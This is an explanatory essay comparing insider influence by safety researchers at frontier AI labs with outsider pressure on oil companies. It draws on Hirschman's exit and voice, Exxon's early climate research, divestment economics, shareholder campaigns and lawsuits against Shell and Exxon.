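# Insider influence inside AI labs compared with outsider pressure on fossil-fuel companies

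## What are insider influence and outsider pressure?

People who think an industry is dangerous can try to change its companies in two broad ways. Insider influence, which campaigners also call the inside game, means trying to change a company from within, as a founder, employee, board member or trusted adviser. Outsider pressure, or the outside game, means trying to change it from outside, through protest, investors, courts, customers, the press or the law. Climate campaigners have mostly used outsider pressure against oil companies. People worried about artificial intelligence have relied much more on insider influence, and many of them work for the companies whose products they fear.

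The oil majors are the largest oil and gas companies, such as ExxonMobil, Shell and BP. Burning their products releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and critics also accuse them of misleading the public about that warming. Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The charges against them are more varied. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, compares the heat waves, drought and rising seas caused by climate change with AI's risks of targeted misinformation, job losses and escape from human control. According to the essay, AI could in the worst case wipe out all human life, which no plausible course of climate change would do.

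People have tried both strategies in both industries. When Exxon scientists briefed the company's managers on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, they were trying to use insider influence. Students who press their university to sell its oil shares, a tactic called divestment, are applying outsider pressure. In AI, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a 2025 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, credits safety researchers inside the labs with winning significant computing power for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. That same year, Michael Trazzi applied outsider pressure by going on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi had been to a small, brief protest before and thought it was too easy to ignore.

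The boundary between the two strategies is less clear than the examples suggest. For a comparison of companies, it is more useful to count only people within the company as insiders, so a regulator is an outsider even when meetings with it are friendly. Campaigners often use a broader definition that includes taking a job in government or talking privately with an official, as does Transformer's article. That definition suits someone choosing between lobbying and marching. Shareholders are harder to classify because they own the company but rarely know what goes on in it. Activists who buy oil shares to vote against the management are outsiders. The same person can also use both strategies, as when an employee resigns and then talks to a newspaper.

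### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members or customers of a failing organisation can leave, which is exit, or stay and object, which is voice. Exit is simple, since a customer who changes brands no longer has the problem. Voice takes effort, annoys people with power and may achieve nothing. People therefore tend to leave when they have a decent alternative and doubt that anyone will listen. They object when they would lose a lot by leaving, when they believe they have some influence, or when loyalty makes them want the organisation to recover. Loyal people may still complain a good deal, because loyalty keeps them in the organisation long enough to do so.

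Exit and voice also affect each other. The threat of exit strengthens voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who might leave. But when leaving is easy, people are more tempted to go, and once gone they can neither threaten to leave nor complain from within. The first to go are often those who noticed the decline earliest and would have argued best. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. Shippers who cared about good service moved their freight to trucks. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing their business did little to discipline it. Voice was "fatally weakened", in Hirschman's phrase, because the customers most likely to force an improvement had left.

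A safety researcher at an AI lab is in much the same position as those shippers. If rival labs would gladly hire the researcher, the threat to leave is believable. But leaving ends the researcher's access to meetings, test results and unreleased models, and the remaining staff have one fewer ally.

A shipper who switches to trucks escapes the bad railway, but someone who thinks AI may kill everyone doesn't escape the danger by resigning. Hirschman draws a related distinction between most settlers who left Europe for America, who soon stopped caring what happened in the places they had left, and émigrés, who keep up the fight from abroad. A researcher who resigns over safety has an émigré's motives and may well keep objecting from outside.

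### Co-optation

Staying carries its own danger, which sociologists call co-optation. Philip Selznick, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), defined it as the process by which an organisation absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency tasked with raising living standards in a poor region of the American South. Powerful local farming interests could have destroyed the agency, so it brought them into its policy-making. This won it the support it needed to survive, but also changed its original goals.

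Selznick separated cases like this one, where an organisation gives up real power to a group strong enough to demand it, from cases where it shares only the appearance of power or the administrative chores. The word "co-optation" has since narrowed towards the second meaning. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) uses it for cases where an institution takes up parts of its critics' case, and often wins their support, without meaningfully acting on their demands or giving them authority over decisions. The paper's example is technology companies, which took arguments about the harms of technology from activists, journalists and critical scholars and promoted a diluted version as "tech ethics".

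Hirschman observed that when a few talented people rise out of a lower class, the upper class may be more secure than if it had kept everyone out. His example was Tokugawa Japan, where high-ranking families adopted promising boys from lower ones during two centuries of peace. A company that hires the ablest members of a protest movement may get a similar benefit, even if it hires them for their skills and they join in good faith.

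Real influence and co-optation can look alike from the outside, because in both cases the company employs its critics, gives them a budget and publishes their work. The difference shows when the critics want something that management does not, which may be rare and usually happens in private.

### What an insider needs

A job at the company is therefore only a start. To change what it does, an insider needs five things.

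- A motive to act. The insider has to care about the danger enough to spend goodwill on it, and perhaps a career. Pay can pull the other way, above all when it comes as shares whose value depends on the company's growth.
- Information. Someone who learns of a worrying test result after the product is on sale can complain about it but can no longer prevent it.
- Authority over decisions. This means the power to delay or change a product, or at least a formal place in the process that decides.
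- Being hard to replace. Hirschman's threat of exit counts for little if the company can fill the post within a month. Rare skills help, and so do colleagues who would leave too.
- Safety from retaliation. An insider who can lose a job, shares or a professional reputation for objecting will object less often, or more softly.

Authority is what a safety team can most easily appear to have while lacking it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper on AI ethics teams in industry, distinguishes these teams' technical work from their efforts to introduce new organisational practices. Technical work, such as building a component that a product team can plug in, needs little more than a willing product team. New practices, such as a procedure that every product must pass before release, typically become standard only when leaders mandate them. So a team can be busy and skilled, and improve many products,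 but still have no say over whether a launch goes ahead.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) drew on interviews with people who do AI ethics work at technology companies. Many of them said their main problem was a lack of support from leadership. They wanted reviews early in development and the authority to require changes before a launch. Without these, individuals had to win over colleagues one by one, however they could. The paper's subtitle refers to the result as the "individualization of risk". The company gets credit for employing ethics staff, while the person who raises an objection bears the consequences if it is badly received. Most of these workers lacked the scarce technical skills of a leading AI researcher, so the finding may not fully apply to safety researchers at frontier labs, who could be better off on the fourth item.

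The five conditions support one another. An engineer who would be hard to replace has some protection from retaliation even without a legal right to it. A board member who hears only what the chief executive chooses to pass on can make little use of their authority. Outsiders usually lack inside information and have no vote in the company's decisions, but the company cannot fire them, and a court or legislature can force changes on it that no employee could.

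### The "fossil fuel community"

The comparison between AI labs and oil companies comes in large part from a 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel "capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on fossil fuel "safety", and everyone would go to the same parties. Alexander wrote that AI safety works this way, absurd as the arrangement sounds. Two of the largest safety teams at the time were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest developers, and people worried about safety had helped found the leading labs.

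Many people in the field believe that AI beyond human control could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to control it, and that the best hope is to delay it until somebody does. The case against closeness to the labs is that helping them build AI faster seems to do the opposite. Environmentalists, by contrast, treat fossil-fuel companies as opponents, and hostile regulation has sometimes stopped an industry almost entirely. Alexander's examples were genetically modified crops in the European Union and nuclear power in the United States.

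Alexander mostly defended safety advocates' friendly relations with the AI labs. He argued that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies most responsive to it, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Friendly relations also had practical benefits. The labs paid for good safety teams and gave them the newest models to study. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or mildly sympathetic, and open conflict might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The labs were also willing to discuss stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had sometimes said that the company might slow down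 as it neared superintelligence.

The strength of this defence depends largely on the gap between the careful companies and the careless ones, and Alexander admitted that the dates were invented. Four extra years might not be worth a worse company in the lead, but thirty might be, because safety research could advance a great deal in that time. The argument about shame is also stronger against protests aimed at one company than against legislation, since a law binds the laggards too. Alexander answered that American law does not bind China. Policy specialists asked in reply whether a deal with China would really be harder than the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, and Alexander granted the point. The promise to slow down near the end is the weakest item on the list, because it relies on executives keeping their word when they will be under the greatest pressure. An insider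 could hold them to it only with some authority over the decision.

Campaigners with first-hand experience of the climate movement have since drawn different lessons from it. Felix De Simone worked in environmental policy before becoming an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of human-level AI. De Simone told Transformer that the lesson of Exxon was that "we shouldn't trust industry", and objected to sorting AI companies into good guys and bad guys. Alexander's argument about shame depends on that sorting. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, was wary of a mass movement. Nguyen thought an alliance with everyone who dislikes AI would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, as in the quarrel over how much water data centres use.

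*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a longtime climate campaigner, is closer to De Simone's view. Climate advocates had severe weather to point to and plenty of policy ideas, but for a long time they lacked a movement strong enough to create political will. That began to change when school strikes, divestment campaigns and lawsuits took the issue beyond the experts. In the essay's view, AI safety now lacks such a movement too. The essay also describes two differences. Climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of labs and perhaps a dozen or two governments matter for AI, which might make the problem more tractable. But the case for restraint is harder to make against AI, because it comes with promises, such as curing cancer, that oil never did.

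The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits much of the careful drafting in America's large climate law of 2022 to organisations that had spent years working on policy and winning the trust of politicians and their staff. This work fits neither category neatly, because it was patient and polite but done by people outside the oil companies. The essay also gives a reason to expect more from insiders this time. Many people who build AI say openly that it is dangerous, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem for much of the climate movement's history. The claim about the fossil fuel industry is doubtful, given that Exxon's own scientists were warning its managers about climate change in the 1970s.

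## Did oil companies have worried insiders too?

Oil companies had worried insiders too, and Exxon is the best-documented case. After its scientists first warned managers about climate change, the company funded their research on it for a few years. Much of this account comes from a 2015 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Inside Climate News, which opened with the article *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed former employees.

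### Black's briefings and the tanker

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, briefed the Management Committee, made up of the chairman, the president and the senior vice presidents. He told them scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. He had no script, so in 1978 he wrote an updated version for colleagues who had missed the talk. *The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978) reported that the best available model predicted 2 to 3°C of warming over most of the earth if carbon dioxide doubled, and two or three times as much near the poles.

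Black called the models primitive and spent a good part of the talk on biologists who thought that cleared forests were also releasing a great deal of carbon. He added that better knowledge might make the predictions worse. In his best-known line, he said humanity had "five to ten years" before hard decisions about energy might become critical. He then described a government research programme that would supply the necessary information in time, so he seems to have wanted research first and decisions afterwards, although Inside Climate News took the line as a call for quick action.

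Exxon began its own research within months. Henry Shaw, who led the work, wanted a team good enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". In 1979 his group fitted out the Esso Atlantic, one of the world's largest supertankers, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and surface water between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. If the oceans absorbed the gas quickly, the industry would have longer to adjust. Exxon lacked the expertise, so it recruited two Columbia University geochemists, Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business*, Takahashi's one non-negotiable condition was that they would publish whatever they found, and Exxon agreed.

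The company had its own reasons for paying. Edward Garvey, the young engineer who ran the equipment, recalled them in testimony to Congress. Garvey (2019), in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, explained that Exxon wanted to earn a "place at the table" when scientists and politicians discussed the problem. Slides that his group prepared for a federal official in March 1979 gave four reasons for the work:

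- Exxon would learn how the greenhouse effect might affect its business.
- It would have a team that could credibly bring it bad news.
- Good information would reduce the risk of inadequate government policy.
- The research would improve the company's image.

The plan worked for a while. In October 1980 Shaw, an oil company scientist, was the only industry representative at a conference of the National Commission on Air Quality, which Congress had set up. His superiors had public affairs staff brief him beforehand on other participants' possible hidden agendas. In written comments that December, Shaw still endorsed the commission's view that it was "timely to consider ways of reducing CO2 emissions now" (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015, *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty*). He wrote this eight years before most politicians took up the subject.

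### The in-house models

From about 1980 Exxon also built computer models of the climate, which cost less than sending instruments to sea. It hired the astronomer Brian Flannery from Harvard and the mathematician Andrew Callegari from New York University, who brought in a former colleague, Martin Hoffert, as a consultant. Hoffert was already alarmed about carbon dioxide and joined because he thought the problem needed everyone's help.

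The modellers didn't soften their results for management. In 1981 a colleague, Werner Glass, wrote for a senior vice president that the early effects of warming would be well short of catastrophic. Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical research laboratory at Exxon, objected that this might be too reassuring. He thought it "distinctly possible" that warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of humanity, because the climate responds to emissions with a delay of decades. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* also describes how the team rejected a study by an MIT scientist who had predicted much milder warming, although a company looking for an excuse could have used that study.

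In September 1982 Cohen told headquarters that the team's results matched the scientific consensus, which was 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, give or take 1.5°C. He warned that publishing them might attract press attention but recommended it anyway, on ethical grounds. Exxon followed his advice. Two months later an environmental affairs manager, Marvin Glaser, sent 15 executives and managers a 43-page primer on the subject. According to the primer, preventing the warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". But it also described big changes in energy use as premature, given the uncertainties and the cost to the world's economies.

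### The cuts and the campaign of doubt

By then the budget was already shrinking. In January 1981 Exxon's planners had advised against expanding the carbon dioxide programme, partly because they saw no near-term threat of legislation. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s* includes a June 1982 memo from A. M. Natkin, who coordinated environmental affairs in the corporate science department. Natkin cut that year's carbon dioxide budget from $900,000 to $385,000 and the next year's to $150,000. He thought this would pay for enough in-house expertise to follow new findings and answer inquiries. Exxon was then spending more than $600 million a year on research and development.

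Exxon ended the tanker project the same year, so abruptly that Garvey's group never finished processing its data. The group's only paper described the instruments. Garvey blamed a slump in the oil market, which also brought layoffs, and left for graduate school in 1983. The slump surely mattered, but the planners' recommendation came first. In 1979 Shaw had argued for the research by saying that legislation affecting the business would probably pass. That argument lost its force once legislation looked distant, because the scientists' standing at Exxon had depended on outside pressure.

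The pressure returned in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun. This time Exxon did not ask its researchers how to adapt. In August an employee, J. M. Carlson, wrote a memo saying that the company's position included emphasising the uncertainty of the science. Around the same time the executive Frank Sprow wrote that further greenhouse research should protect the value of Exxon's oil, gas and coal and preserve its business options. Sprow later told the Wall Street Journal that Exxon adopted this approach as policy (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023).

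In 1989 a manager named LeVine briefed Exxon's directors on the known science. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader*, he told them that data confirmed the rise in greenhouse gases. Exxon nevertheless helped found and lead the Global Climate Coalition, a business alliance that lobbied against limits on emissions. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, falsely told an oil congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. He also mocked climate models, although Exxon had been good at climate modeling.

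Some of the scientists later sided with Raymond. Flannery survived the layoffs, became Exxon's chief scientist and was a prominent sceptic by the early 1990s. Salary doesn't explain Cohen's change of mind well, since he wrote in 2008 that the evidence had convinced him while he worked at Exxon, and that he came to find it flimsy only after looking more closely.

### How good was the science?

In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's forecasts with later temperatures in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for temperature projections that included the amount of carbon dioxide assumed. They found 16, in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

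Supran and colleagues scored each projection in two ways, from its publication to 2019 or to its last year if that came sooner. The simpler test compared the predicted warming per decade with the observed warming. But a good climate model can fail that test if its users guess future emissions wrongly. The second test therefore compared the warming produced by a given amount of extra trapped heat, which climate scientists call radiative forcing. The measure is

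iTCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT/ΔF is the change in temperature for each unit of forcing and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the margin of error (the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to include zero).

Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some documents showed high, low and central scenarios on one graph. If each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 passed the second. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were therefore accurate, depending on the method. They predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from the same era. The least accurate projection, which predicted too much warming, was one that Black had taken from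 an outside source and shown the executives in 1977.

These results show that Exxon's scientists understood the problem about as well as anyone did, but they can't show what its executives thought of it. Five of the 12 documents were also published papers, so Exxon was hardly hiding its models from other scientists. But the models conflicted with what its leaders told the public. In 1999, for instance, Raymond said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation".

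ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, rejects this account. In 2015 it accused activists of "deliberately cherry-picked" employee statements to suggest that its researchers had reached definite conclusions decades ago. It pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers and to other statements in which its scientists had acknowledged how unsettled the field was. When the 2023 study appeared, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that people who suggest "we knew" are wrong (*Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it*, 2023). Econlib's *Exxon and Climate Change*, which criticizes the investigation, adds that the documents came from employees with different beliefs at different times, and that none of them records a decision to mislead the public.

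This is partly right. Black and Callegari both hedged a good deal, and journalists have tended to quote the alarming half of a memo. But the scientists reported uncertainty about the size and timing of the warming. Their error ranges averaged 21%, close to the 16% of independent researchers, and excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. ExxonMobil's own list of papers also has a gap from 1986 to 1990, the years when climate change became a political issue. The two sides hardly disagree about whether worried insiders existed, since the company itself maintains that it identified the risks early and took them seriously.

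### Total, BP and Shell

*Early warnings and emerging accountability* (2021), by Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Benjamin Franta, traces knowledge of global warming at another oil company, France's Total, back to 1971, when its staff magazine published a geographer's article on the danger. In 1986 Bernard Tramier, the environmental director of Elf, which later merged with Total, warned Elf's executives that warming was coming and that the industry would have to prepare to defend itself. The three historians found that Total was promoting doubt about the science by the late 1980s. A decade later it accepted the science in public and argued for delay instead. Like Shaw in his case for the tanker, Tramier presented climate change to his superiors as a threat to the business.

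At BP, the worried insider was the chief executive, John Browne. In a speech at Stanford University in May 1997, he argued that companies should act once the possibility of climate change could not be discounted, without waiting for proof. BP had already left the Global Climate Coalition. In 1998 Browne promised to cut emissions from BP's operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and BP met the target about eight years early with the help of an internal emissions trading scheme. No Exxon scientist achieved anything comparable. But the target excluded emissions from the fuel BP sold, which make up most of an oil company's emissions. Browne was also buying two American oil companies, Amoco and Arco, during this period.

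Browne left in 2007, and BP gave up its solar business in 2011. Another chief executive, Bernard Looney, tried again in 2020 with a plan to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. BP weakened the target to 25% in 2023, and Looney left later that year for unrelated reasons. In February 2025 his successor, Murray Auchincloss, dropped the planned decline. With an activist shareholder pressing for higher returns, Auchincloss raised spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and reduced planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year. In December 2025 BP chose Meg O'Neill, the head of an Australian oil and gas producer, to replace him.

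Shell's would-be reformers were less senior. In December 2020 the Financial Times reported that several clean-energy executives had left amid disagreement over how fast the company should move away from oil, though that may not have been why all of them left. They included Marc van Gerven, who had run solar, storage and onshore wind, and Katherine Dixon, who had worked on energy transition strategy. Caroline Dennett, a safety consultant who had worked for Shell for 11 years, publicly explained why she was ending the relationship in May 2022, in an email to some 1,400 executives and staff. She accused Shell of causing extreme harm and of planning to extract more oil and gas while claiming a safety ambition of doing no harm. As a contractor she was a borderline insider, and she risked losing a major client rather than a career inside the company.

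### Which conditions were missing?

Exxon's scientists clearly had a motive and information, two of the five things an insider needs. Cohen was worried enough to correct a colleague's reassuring draft, and the projections show that the team's information was good. That information reached the top of the company through Black and Shaw.

Above all, the worried insiders lacked authority. Their job was to assess and advise, and their findings could not stop an investment or a lobbying campaign. Their work did have some effect on business decisions. Throughout the 1980s, for example, Exxon worried about developing a huge gas field off Indonesia because of the carbon dioxide it would release. But executives decided how much weight to give such concerns, and after 1988 they gave more weight to protecting the company's reserves.

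Exxon could also easily do without the scientists. It needed geologists and engineers to produce oil, but not climate modellers. Natkin's $150,000 paid to keep someone who could answer questions. If Shaw's whole team had threatened to resign, the company would have lost some prestige, but it could have kept producing oil.

Retaliation is harder to judge. The documents show managers encouraging the scientists to publish, and nothing suggests that Exxon punished Black or Cohen for their warnings. But Exxon had less to retaliate against in the early 1980s, because the researchers never publicly opposed its plans. ExxonMobil did dismiss two scientists in 2020, but that dispute was about the value of its oil assets.

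Browne had the authority they lacked and used it, but only while he held the job. His successors had the same power to reverse course, and investors wanted them to use it. The executives who left Shell in 2020 could go easily because the growing renewables industry wanted their skills. As with Hirschman's railway, the company lost some of the people most likely to press for change, shortly before it presented a new strategy in February 2021.

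## What has outsider pressure done to oil companies?

Exxon's managers paid for climate research while they expected legislation, and cut the budget when the threat of legislation receded. Since about 2012, campaigners outside the industry have tried to revive that threat by pressing investors to sell oil shares, challenging managements at annual meetings, going to court and blocking roads.

### Divestment

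The divestment campaign was modeled on one from the 1980s, when universities and churches sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The climate group 350.org began counting fossil-fuel pledges in 2012. Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database*, which continues the count, lists 1,731 institutions worth about $40.76 trillion. That sum covers roughly everything the institutions own, so the oil shares they have sold are worth far less. During the UN climate summit in November 2026, 33 faith institutions announced new pledges, according to ICN's *As COP31 meets, new wave of faith institutions divest from fossil fuels* (2026).

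Selling a share of Exxon takes no money from the company, which received its money when it first issued the share. The sale only replaces one owner with another. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two indirect ways the sale could still affect the company. The new owner might press the company harder than the old one did, but this is unlikely, since the old owner sold because of concern about the climate. Or the sale might raise the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing it. To find a buyer, the seller has to accept a lower price, which gives the buyer a higher return on the same expected profits. The company then needs a higher expected return from a new oil field to justify developing it, so it should develop fewer fields.

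The size of this effect depends on how far the price has to fall. Berk and van Binsbergen compare a market in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies with one in which nobody refuses. The resulting change in the cost of capital of dirty companies, relative to clean ones, is approximately

ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

where ΔR is the gap between dirty and clean companies with divestment and ΔR* is the gap without it. The other terms, with the values Berk and van Binsbergen use for the United States, are:

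- MRP, the market risk premium, is the extra yearly return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds (6%).
- V_D is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's value (27%).
- γ is the share of investors' wealth that refuses to hold them (2%). The remaining investors have to absorb these shares, which is why the formula divides γ by 1 − γ.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of clean and dirty shares (0.93). If it is close to 1, one kind is a good substitute for the other, and buyers need little persuading.

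With these numbers the effect is 0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²), or about 0.000044, which is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that raised $1 billion would have to earn an extra $44,000 a year, which is very unlikely to stop an oil project. If a third of all investors divested, the effect would still be only about 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen think more than 80% would have to divest before companies changed their plans much. They also found that when a company joined an index of socially responsible firms, its share price rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

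"Dirty" here means any large American company outside that index, so the estimate is not specific to oil. For oil alone, V_D would be smaller but 1 − ρ² would be larger, because oil shares move less closely with the rest of the market. These changes would partly cancel out. A more serious limitation is that the model treats divestment only as a change in who is willing to hold the shares.

Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, think this leaves out the main effect. They regard a divestment pledge as a public statement of disapproval that people take seriously because the investor acts on it. Their leading example is Ireland, whose parliament told the national investment fund to sell its fossil-fuel holdings. The fund owned about €1.5 million of shares in Exxon, which was then worth $354 billion, and it held shares in only 16 of the 40 American companies with the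 largest coal, oil and gas reserves. Yet shares in those 40 companies fell 3.4% relative to the world stock market in the week around a first vote in January 2017, and 4.1% around the law's adoption in July 2018. Shares in high-emitting companies in other industries fell too, although the law did not cover them. Becht and colleagues conclude that investors had come to expect more climate regulation. Ireland later passed a climate law, in 2021, that committed it to issuing no new exploration licences.

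A one-week window can also pick up unrelated news. Crude prices fell sharply on 11 July 2018, as Libya prepared to reopen its oil ports, and a comparison with the world stock market doesn't remove that effect. Becht and colleagues found that share prices also fell after other widely shared pledges, so their evidence isn't limited to Ireland. But a chief executive can wait out a fall of a few per cent in the share price.

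The cost of capital that managers perceive may matter more, because they use it to decide which projects to approve. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, collected these figures from companies' calls with investors. Greener and browner companies gave similar figures until 2016, but from then until 2023 the greener companies' figures were about one percentage point lower, a gap more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Of the largest energy companies and utilities, 53, including BP, Shell and TotalEnergies, gave separate figures for their divisions. On average, they required a return about one percentage point lower on renewable energy than on fossil fuels.

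The growth of sustainable investing tracks this gap closely, but that growth includes money moving into green companies as well as out of oil. Governments were also supporting renewable energy, and a wind farm with a long contract for its electricity is a safer investment than an oil field. Gormsen and colleagues accept that their results do not prove sustainable investors caused the difference within companies.

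The evidence on whether outsider pressure has raised oil companies' borrowing costs is mixed. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University found no sign that investors with environmental and social criteria had made debt more expensive for oil and gas companies. By contrast, the University of Zurich's *Fossil fuel firms face growing loan rates* describes a study in which companies with larger fossil-fuel reserves paid higher rates on bank loans, especially in countries with strict climate policies. *Corporate Net Zero Transition and Financing Cost* (Zhou, Williams and Shrimali, 2026) found that energy companies and utilities that disclosed more about their net-zero plans borrowed more cheaply in Europe, but not in North America. Lenders seem to charge for climate risk mainly where they expect governments to act. Banks also continue to finance the industry. *Banking on Climate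 Chaos* (2026), a report by campaign groups, calculates that the 65 largest banks committed $8.7 trillion to fossil fuels over ten years.

Investors can also use the threat of divestment to strengthen their voice, much as Hirschman described. The Church of England began a five-year programme of talks with oil and gas companies in 2018. In June 2023 it excluded Shell, BP, ExxonMobil and eight others from its investments, complaining that the energy majors "have not listened", but said it would reconsider if they met its climate criteria. Becht (2025), in *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions*, uses the case to argue that selling and persuading can work together. He also asks why American states would pass laws against divestment if it had no effect. Such laws may be popular with voters in oil-producing states whether or not divestment hurts anyone.

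### Shareholder votes

Mark van Baal, who founded the Dutch shareholder group Follow This, told Gas Outlook, an energy news site, that divestment transfers shares to less responsible owners. He wants investors to keep their shares and vote. Shareholders elect a company's directors and can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, so an investor with very few shares can win a vote if the large funds agree.

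The most famous success came at ExxonMobil on 26 May 2021, when shareholders elected three of the four board candidates nominated by the hedge fund Engine No. 1, over management's opposition. The fund had bought only 0.02% of the company, according to Burridge (2021), and the board had 12 seats. It argued that Exxon had invested badly and was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels. Exxon had lost more than $22 billion in 2020, so this argument could persuade even a fund manager with no interest in the climate. Large asset managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, supported some of the candidates. Van Wert (2021), in the business school case study *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*, thought the vote might prove a watershed. The new directors were the refining executive Gregory Goff, the renewables expert Kaisa Hietala and the former energy official Alexander Karsner (Argus Media,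 *ExxonMobil loses third board seat to activist*, 2021).

The campaign had turned three outsiders into board members, with far more formal authority than Black or Cohen ever had. In *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats*, written before the final count, Morningstar expected more long-term planning and probably less spending. In 2022 Exxon promised to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but like BP's 1998 target, this excluded emissions from the fuel it sells.

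Exxon's capital and exploration budget rose despite outsider pressure, from about $17 billion in 2021 to $28.4 billion in 2025 (*ExxonMobil 2025 earnings soar as resilient growth strategy pays off*). Output rose from about 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to 4.7 million, which ExxonMobil described as its highest in more than 40 years. Part of this growth came from buying the shale producer Pioneer in 2024, which transferred existing wells to a new owner, but the rest is hard to reconcile with a shift away from oil and gas.

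The other nine directors could outvote Engine No. 1's three, but the main explanation may be that the fund had campaigned on long-term returns. When oil prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, producing more oil became the obvious way to raise returns, and a climate argument based on profit lost force.

Shareholder proposals have fared worse. In American companies most of them only advise the board, and a company that wants to keep one off the ballot usually asks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, whether its rules allow that. In January 2024 Exxon instead sued Follow This and the American investment firm Arjuna Capital in federal court in Texas over their proposal that it cut emissions faster, including those of its customers. Exxon argued that the two were abusing the rules to resubmit ideas that other shareholders had already rejected.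 A similar Follow This proposal had won more than a quarter of the votes in 2022 but only about a tenth in 2023.

The two investors withdrew the proposal within weeks, but Exxon continued its lawsuit. In May the judge dropped Follow This from the case because his court had no jurisdiction over a Dutch group. In June he dismissed the rest as moot, after Arjuna promised not to submit such proposals to Exxon again. Exxon got what it wanted without a ruling on whether the proposal was proper. Some large pension funds objected, and the California fund CalPERS voted against the whole board, but shareholders re-elected every director.

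Follow This put no resolutions to the oil majors in 2025, citing a lack of support from investors, and Exxon's annual meeting that year had no shareholder proposals at all. The SEC weakened the tactic further in November 2025, when its staff announced that they would not assess most requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season. Companies could largely decide for themselves whether they had grounds to exclude a proposal, and shareholders who disagreed might have to sue.

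### Courts

A court can order a company to act regardless of what its directors and shareholders want. The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie won the most ambitious order of this kind on the same day as the Exxon vote. The district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers' use of Shell's products, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those.

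In November 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company must cut emissions. It also doubted that an order on customers' emissions would help the climate. Shell resells a great deal of fuel that other companies produce, so it could comply by giving up some of that trade, and a competitor would sell the same fuel. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was still in progress in October 2026, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a work by a longtime critic of Shell.

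The appeal court's point about competitors is a problem for every campaign against a single oil company. It is weaker against limits on new fields, because competitors can replace a trader more easily than they can replace oil left in the ground. Higher prices would still encourage some extra production elsewhere.

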